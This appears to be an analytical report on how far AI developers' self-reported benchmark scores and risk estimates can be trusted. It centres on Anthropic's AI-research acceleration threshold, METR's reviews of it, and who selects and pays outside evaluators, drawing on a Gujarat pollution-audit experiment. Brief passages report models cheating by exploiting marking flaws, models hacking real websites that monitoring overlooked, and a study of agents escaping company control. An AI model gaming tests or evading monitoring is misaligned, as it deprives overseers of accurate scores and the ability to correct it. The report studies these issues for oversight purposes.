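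A larger comparison from 2026, *Close, But How Close?*, found an even smaller gap. According to *How We Built This*, which explains its method, the study matched developers' scores with independent ones for the same model and benchmark, using data up to 21 March 2026. Developers' scores were higher by about 0.2 percentage points on average. The researchers list many limitations. Only 15 benchmarks had enough matching scores, a language model checked whether the pairs were comparable, and an audit of the method found 27 problems. The researchers also set aside pairs with unusually large gaps to avoid data-entry errors, but doing so could have removed some of the worst exaggerations.

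Larger gaps remain on tests in which the model uses tools to work through a long task. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified was eight points above Epoch AI's, and gu-log reports that a smaller gap remained for GPT-5.2. Such gaps can come from the tester's choice of API provider, the company whose servers run the model, rather than from the developer. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which this choice caused the largest differences in scores.

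LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* compared companies' claims about 49 coding models with independent tests and users' votes. The correlation between claims and evidence was 0.79, so the claims are informative but far from perfect. Claims for DeepSeek's models were higher relative to the evidence than claims for OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But the site measures each model against the general relationship between claims and evidence, so it cannot show whether the industry as a whole exaggerates. The figures for individual companies also rest on few models, with only four from DeepSeek.

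These comparisons cover only scores that somebody else has tried to reproduce. A developer can still leave out the benchmarks on which its model does badly. If it has trained the model on the test questions, an outside tester will get the same inflated score. *The novelty exposed* found that only eight of the 40 reports it examined included any evaluation by a third party.

Outside testers also have to make judgements, including how to count attempts in which a model cheats, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the marking. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to LayerLens' *The Score on the Box*, METR's estimate for one model in 2026 was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

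## Developers' risk estimates compared with outside reviews

Outside testers can rerun a benchmark, but estimates of how fast a company's research is moving, and of how dangerous the results could be, rely on records that only the company holds. The best-documented case concerns AI research acceleration, meaning how many times faster AI development is than before AI systems contributed much to it. Anthropic published several estimates of its own acceleration in 2026, and METR, the non-profit that created RE-Bench, reviewed them.

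### The threshold of twofold progress

Models that help to build their successors could make other dangers arrive sooner, so Anthropic has set a threshold for this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

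The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to research. Doubling it means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for training triples and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, for a ninefold increase overall. At double the rate, the yearly increase would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

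Crossing a threshold had greater consequences for Anthropic before February 2026, when the company rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause. It now plans other measures, such as completing ambitious security projects and logging all critical AI development work so that AI can search the logs for problems. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers models past the threshold. It has promised to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

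In the threshold model described earlier, these changes reduce V, the gain from reporting a value below the line, but not to zero. The safeguards cost money, and a company that crossed the line before finishing them would have to admit that it had missed its own plan. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed the line, since its chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" give final approval to each Risk Report.

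### The February 2026 Risk Report

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report, which assesses catastrophic risk from its models, every three to six months. On 10 February, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

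In its February Risk Report, Anthropic judged that there was a "very low" risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Much of its criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and badly framed questions. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

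One respondent did not answer one of the questions, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as negative in its summary. In a survey of 20 people, one answer is 5 per cent of the total, so the mistake could matter. It looks more like carelessness than design, but a company may check a result less carefully when it is the one it hoped for.

METR's more serious objection was to Anthropic's argument itself, which concentrated on whether AI could completely automate research and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed it up before then. Even if every employee surveyed said that the model could not replace them, that would be no evidence against a doubling of the pace of research.

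METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. If METR had relied only on what Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had apparently reached the right answer without adequately supporting it. METR also found that the Risk Report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that Anthropic had not published, which made it hard for readers to judge the conclusion themselves.

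Anthropic planned to revise the Risk Report in response, and METR published a second review that anticipated the changes. But staff surveys remained in dispute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question behind a later survey and how long people spent answering it. If Anthropic did not think the survey meant much, Redwood Research wanted it to say so or leave such surveys out.

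### The August 2026 Risk Report

The next Risk Report covered the models Anthropic was using on 15 July, including Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company intended to keep Model 2 for internal use.

Anthropic concluded that its models could not yet replace its researchers, based partly on a test called CoBench. In this test, a model must find the root causes of problems that arose inside the company and that somebody had already solved. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 per cent of the problems, up from 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

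Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was closer to the threshold, a factor of 2. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

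In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Using figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, METR calculated that one leading indicator put the acceleration at 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

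These two judgements are compatible. Anthropic regards a doubling as a "potential early warning" of much faster progress, in which AI improves AI so quickly that effective scale grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a single year. A company could double its pace and still be far from that.

It is also easier to agree that a risk is "low" than to agree on a number. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz would have been inclined to call it "medium", and doubts that anyone has strictly defined the three terms. He also objects that Anthropic relied on monitoring to catch misbehaviour, although it had overlooked three cases of its models hacking real websites until events at OpenAI prompted it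 to review old tests. Unlike the claim about a factor of 2, a rating with no agreed probability is too vague for outsiders to check.

### METR's November 2026 assessment

On 5 November, METR published a much fuller study of Anthropic's acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, without payment from Anthropic. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

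Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Because the index can add harder tests, it can remain useful after models get nearly everything right on a single benchmark.

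The acceleration is the index's slope after October 2025 divided by its slope before. If the index had risen by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR placed unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by dating them from when most employees could start using them.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
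| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The index also has no natural unit, so whether a rise from 140 to 150 represents as much progress as a rise from 150 to 160 depends on assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks. Different assumptions produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

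The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations, with opposite implications. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the combined data a poor guide to Anthropic's own pace. Brinsa also mentions that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025. This slow starting point matters for the policy because the threshold requires the fastest sustained rate to double.

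Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. That argument became hard to sustain once METR added newer, unreleased models, which made a lasting change in the rate more plausible.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace was 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher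 said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

METR's judgement of "about 2" also draws on evidence that the public cannot see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. On the published evidence alone, an acceleration of 1.5 would be as easy to defend as one of 2.

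### Why staff reported a speed-up of 12 times

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One reason for caution is the trial in which programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

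But a twelvefold gain in personal speed would be consistent with a doubling of the company's progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why personal speed should increase much more than company progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

In the policy's example, computing power and better methods each contribute a threefold improvement a year. If computing power keeps growing at that rate, methods must improve 27-fold to reach an 81-fold total. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods must advance three times as fast as before. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

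Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, the rate at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling that rate with the same computing power for experiments therefore takes nine times the labour, and the range of two to three becomes four to nine. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten because easy discoveries come first.

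The estimate of ten is close to the staff's figure of 12, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and a different assumption about the importance of experiments would change it considerably.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the "doubling" in its threshold referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. On Cotra's simple assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress in methods by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, so a threshold based on productivity would have been much easier to meet.

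Anthropic may already have met it by the summer. The company had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, but warned in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had still more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with it.

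The wording before the April clarification already referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which fits the definition Anthropic chose better than the one it rejected. It would therefore be unfair to say that the clarification changed the standard after the fact.

### The securities filing and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a filing called an S-1. Cotra quotes an early November version in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on its observations of current models.

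The policy allows for this, since it counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. But it sets no limit on how far ahead the company should look. A developer that forecasts steady acceleration will expect to double its pace eventually, so the policy's effect depends heavily on whether "expect" means next month or next year. METR's findings gave Anthropic some grounds for expecting a doubling soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

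Relying on expected progress also allowed Anthropic to concede that it had met the threshold without withdrawing its August statement, which was about the present. That may have been convenient, but it was also more cautious, because an early warning is of very little use to a company that waits until it is certain it has observed a doubling.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied to METR on X. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, although it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

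### Shading, honest uncertainty or caution about rivals

The August episode resembles what the threshold model predicts. The estimate of 1.97 was just below the 2 that would have triggered the duty, and the public wording was more reassuring than the private wording. Anthropic also had an interest in a low number, which Holden Karnofsky had described under the company's earlier policy.

However, the private central estimate was also below 2. If Anthropic really believed this, the public statement was more likely true than false, and the distortion in the estimate itself was close to zero. But the public version left out the uncertainty. A forecaster who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain and announces a dry day will usually be right, but has not reported the forecast honestly. The chance that a company has crossed a line is the important part for anyone who wants to know whether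 it has.

Several facts make a deliberate attempt to mislead less likely. Anthropic gave METR the private version and had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, yet the review still revealed how the two versions differed. The policy also requires the company to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, any of whom could compare it with the public one. The clearest duty a low estimate would have let Anthropic avoid was an outside review, which it had invited anyway. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down.

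Honest uncertainty explains much of the rest. If METR could not exclude 1.3 or 3 after eleven weeks with the company's data, Anthropic's staff could sincerely have put the figure on either side of 2. Published estimates varied for months. Mowshowitz cites two Anthropic system cards, one for Opus 5.5, issued in late September, that gave an acceleration of at least 1.5, and one for a Haiku model that gave about 1.7. Outsiders with no stake in Anthropic's threshold had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

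Developers have good reason to keep training methods and the results of particular experiments from rivals, but this is a poor explanation for the wording of the estimate, because a competitor would learn almost nothing more from "roughly 2" than from "not yet 2".

Anthropic was most likely honestly unsure of the number and settled on one that suited it, perhaps without anyone intending to. A single estimate isn't enough to establish this. If later Risk Reports also describe close calls as falling on the convenient side of a threshold, chance will become a much less plausible explanation. Mowshowitz expects developers to treat their thresholds loosely in both directions. He thinks a company would find a way to ignore a crossed threshold if the model seemed harmless, and would act on a model that seemed dangerous even if it was technically below the threshold.

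### What is known about other developers

METR could compare Anthropic's public and private estimates only because Anthropic showed it both. Outside reviewers cannot make embarrassing discoveries at a developer that doesn't admit them, so judging developers by the number of such discoveries would make the most open company look the least honest. The Associated Press considered METR's findings significant because most details about the technology and its risks had come from AI companies themselves (*Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, carried by Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

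The November assessment covered only Anthropic, but other developers have accepted some outside scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside a company could escape its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR does not list xAI among the participants. The study did not assess how much AI speeds up research, so it cannot show whether the other companies' estimates of acceleration are more or less reliable than Anthropic's. OpenAI has published measurements of how AI affects its research, but it made those measurements itself.

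Outsiders can usually check only whether a company has followed its published policy. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to act when their models crossed them. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, found disputed cases at several of these developers. Two examples are OpenAI's reading of its cybersecurity safeguards and xAI's exemption for a coding model, both described earlier. xAI also published its complete policy six months late, after a first draft that was mostly placeholders.

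Google's case depended on whether a product was new. Its policy calls for fresh safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode that gives its Gemini model more time to reason. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract puzzle test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

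When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, the evaluations Google first cited were for the older model, Gemini 3 Pro.

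Google may well have tested the model properly, and Gallagher's inference about which model was running could be mistaken. An outside reviewer with access to Google's records could probably have settled both points in an afternoon. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a release. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Gallagher cites, found that 12 companies published or updated safety policies in 2025 but that outside assessments of their compliance were still limited.

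## Who chooses and pays the checker

AI developers usually choose their own outside evaluators, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this kind of arrangement matters comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where researchers also tested a remedy.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, many of the factories in Gujarat with the greatest potential to pollute have had to send the state's Pollution Control Board a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons a year and measures the pollutants in the wastewater and smoke. The rules looked strict. The Board could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no auditor could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. A factory that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

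In practice few people trusted the audit results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The Board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

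The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a reformed audit, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- **Selection:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Payment:** The auditor's fee came from a central fund. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
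- **Back-checks:** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **A bonus for accuracy, in the second year only:** The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Checking even one visit in five can be a strong deterrent. If an auditor invented the readings from ten visits, the engineers had an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of re-measuring at least one of them.

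Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know that this might happen, so the visits measured how honest the old system was.

### False reports and real emissions

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old system reported that 93 per cent of plants met it, and they placed 73 per cent of all plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

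If the plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, the back-checks would have clustered below the limit too. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, and an auditor who only wanted to hide violations would have had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement.

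| | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that passed in the audit, beyond the share that passed in back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

The last row shows the main result. Under the old system, 56 per cent of readings met the legal limits in the back-checks, but the auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. The reform cut that gap by about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since the assigned auditors still reported far too many particle readings just under the limit.

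The same audit firms reported more honestly at plants that had not hired them, so the result cannot be explained by the possibility that better auditors volunteered for the reformed scheme. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it.

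About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For organic waste in water at some plants, it was about 200 milligrams per litre, so a fifth of one is about 40, more than the legal limit of 30 at those plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

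The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, however, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. When the Board's own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10 per cent of the time. Above ten times the limit, it did so more than 70 per cent of the time. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the Board was likely to act on them.

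The estimate for emissions is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few plants with extremely high readings affect it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They defend the larger figure, arguing that the extreme readings were probably real because those plants had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

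About 30 per cent of plants in both groups filed no audit in a typical year. The reform did not change that, and honest auditors could not help at plants that did not let them in.

### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. There were too few plants to test the measures separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the measures would work alone. If a plant could still choose its auditor, a central fund would not stop it from looking for a lenient one. Back-checks would be a weak deterrent if leniency still brought in customers. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher pay or return it to the plant as a kickback.

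The bonus started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests paying for accuracy helped even after the other changes were in place. The timing was not random, though, so something else that changed at the start of 2010 could have contributed.

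The study also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors and back-checkers who deal with each other for longer might start to collude. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was $7,300, but call these figures tentative.

A second arm of the experiment tested the simpler idea of inspecting plants more often. The researchers hired recently retired Board staff and raised the number of inspections from about two a year to about four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate account written for one of the project's funders, gives preliminary results. The Board cited the extra-inspection plants for more violations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The researchers attribute the small drop to the several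 steps between an inspection and a penalty.

The estimated effects were 0.21 for honest audits and 0.1 for inspections, but the margin of error on the first easily includes the second, so these estimates don't show that honest audits work and inspections don't. The result still counts against the idea that more checking is enough by itself, whatever happens to the findings.

Duflo and colleagues recommended that the Board adopt random assignment, back-checks and fixed fees. In 2015 the Board issued guidelines under which it assigns auditors at random.

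### METR and its donors

METR, an AI evaluation organization that reviewed Anthropic's estimates of research acceleration, does not charge the companies it assesses. It also refuses donations from leading AI companies and their employees. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK government's AI Security Institute and people at the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

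METR accepts free use of developers' models. It describes this access as significant, and it needs the models for its evaluations, research and engineering. A developer that withdrew free access would leave METR worse off. METR could presumably pay for publicly sold models, but it could not buy access to unreleased models or internal records anywhere else.

METR has solved the problem of payment better than that of selection. Anthropic's chief executive named METR as an example when he promised in September 2026 to bring evaluators inside the company, and by October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The Gujarat researchers' reasoning about central funds also applies here, since an auditor who takes no money from the plant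 may still want the plant to choose it again. For METR, the reward for being chosen again would be access and influence.

Gyges also objects to personal connections. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. That may be right, but a small field where nearly all the experts know each other would have trouble meeting those rules.

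METR's conduct is some evidence that it was not mainly concerned with keeping its place as an evaluator. It called Anthropic's argument in the February Risk Report inadequate, and in its review of the August report it published differences between the company's public and private wording. It could easily have avoided doing either. But outsiders cannot tell whether METR would have been harsher if it had a guaranteed right to return. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed one METR review in October, although the company removed nothing from it.

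Donors can have interests as well. Many people who fund research on catastrophic risk from AI already believe the risk is serious, so an evaluator that kept finding no serious risk might struggle to raise money. Other donors may own shares in AI companies, which would create the opposite pressure. Nobody has measured either effect.

### Evaluators that take the industry's money

By contrast, Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, allows itself to accept money from developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations, provided it discloses this. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32 per cent of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unconditional donations. Transluce had received nothing from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations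 when it last updated the policy.

These donors are separate from the companies and may well want tough evaluations. But if their wealth is largely in those companies' shares, a damaging report could reduce what they have to give. Disclosure lets readers allow for this incentive but does not remove it. In India, rating agencies favoured companies that bought other services from them, even though they had to disclose the connection.

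Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture is closest to the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

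A developer might turn to a commercial firm partly because donations may never pay for evaluation on the scale that the largest developers now plan. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, while METR asked donors in its *november 2025 progress report* (2025) for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

Accenture is also less vulnerable than a small evaluator would be. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, so the parent company could lose Anthropic's business without much difficulty. But the unit that does the evaluations might depend on Anthropic far more, as a rating agency's structured products business depended on a few investment banks. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that leading models were unsafe to use could hurt those sales, even if Anthropic never complained.

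Taxpayers, not developers, fund government institutes, and a developer cannot replace their staff. But the institutes have often depended on developers for access to their models. In 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic let the US AI Safety Institute test new models under voluntary agreements. A government may also hope that AI companies will invest in its country or beat foreign competitors, which would give its institute a reason to soften its criticism.

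| Checker | Who selects it | Who pays it | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat auditor, reformed system | Researchers, by lottery | A central fund | The researchers or the Board |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, with free use of models from developers | Anthropic or METR |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, subject to any contract |
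| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government, or the developer where access is voluntary |

### Anthropic's conditions for independence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the qualities the company looks for in an evaluator. Under its definition of independence, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

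Neither of Anthropic's main partnerships fits this definition perfectly. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the payments may amount to financial dependence for the unit doing the work even if they don't for the whole firm. METR takes no money, but its team at Anthropic uses equipment and workspace that the company supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). There are sensible security reasons for keeping confidential material on the company's own machines, but the arrangement means that the team would have to stop work immediately if Anthropic told it to leave.

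The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written a more detailed standard called AEF-1, which requires members to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. By his account, its employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, used to consult for it or have a job offer from it, and the standard allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

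His most important criticism is that the standard cannot deal with future access. An evaluator that owns no shares, takes no fee and has never worked for the developer would pass almost any test based on money, but it could still fear losing access after a harsh report. A rule about the evaluator cannot fix this, because the developer decides whether to invite it back. The Gujarat reform dealt with the problem by taking the choice of auditor away from the plant.

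### Whether a lottery would work for AI

In a similar scheme for AI, developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign evaluators and pay them from the fund. A different evaluator would repeat a random sample of the tests. Anthropic prefers pooled funding, which is one part of this scheme, but the Gujarat study gives little reason to expect pooled funding to work by itself.

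The first obstacle is the small number of evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more wanted to join the reformed scheme than it had room for. Their work was also routine enough for any certified team to do. An AI evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, and reassigning evaluators by lottery every year would waste much of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem with financial auditors, who must learn a client's books, and suggested assigning them for longer than a year. Developers would also have to trust an evaluator they don't know with their most valuable secrets.

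Measurement is harder to fix. If two engineers sample the same chimney ten days apart with the same equipment, a large gap between their readings needs explaining. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Without something definite to check, even an independent auditor may have little to report.

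This objection is strong for overall judgements of risk, on which honest reviewers can differ widely, but much weaker for narrower claims. A second evaluator could repeat a sample of benchmark runs, recount survey responses or confirm that a company monitored as large a share of its agents' activity as it said. A back-check would find errors like Anthropic's mistaken treatment of a missing survey answer. A bonus for accuracy would also make sense for these claims, but not for a verdict that a risk is "low".

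*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that grade how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest covers audits of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest requires continuous verification by methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This scale would stop a company from presenting a brief review as a thorough one. It would also need to account for who chooses and pays the auditor, because deep access is of limited value if the auditor is afraid to use it.

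The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's association, whose members include the leading American developers, describes a more modest role for outsiders. It says third-party assessments can bring expertise and perspectives that "complement internal safety work" when used "in appropriate contexts". They might, for instance, confirm that a developer's internal testing methods are effective. On this view, the developer's own assessment remains the main one. That is reasonable where the developer knows most about the model, but if developers also decide which contexts are appropriate, they can keep outsiders away from the estimates that most need checking.

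### What laws and pledges require

American states have mostly required developers to disclose outside evaluation, not to undergo it. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, makes large developers explain in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor.

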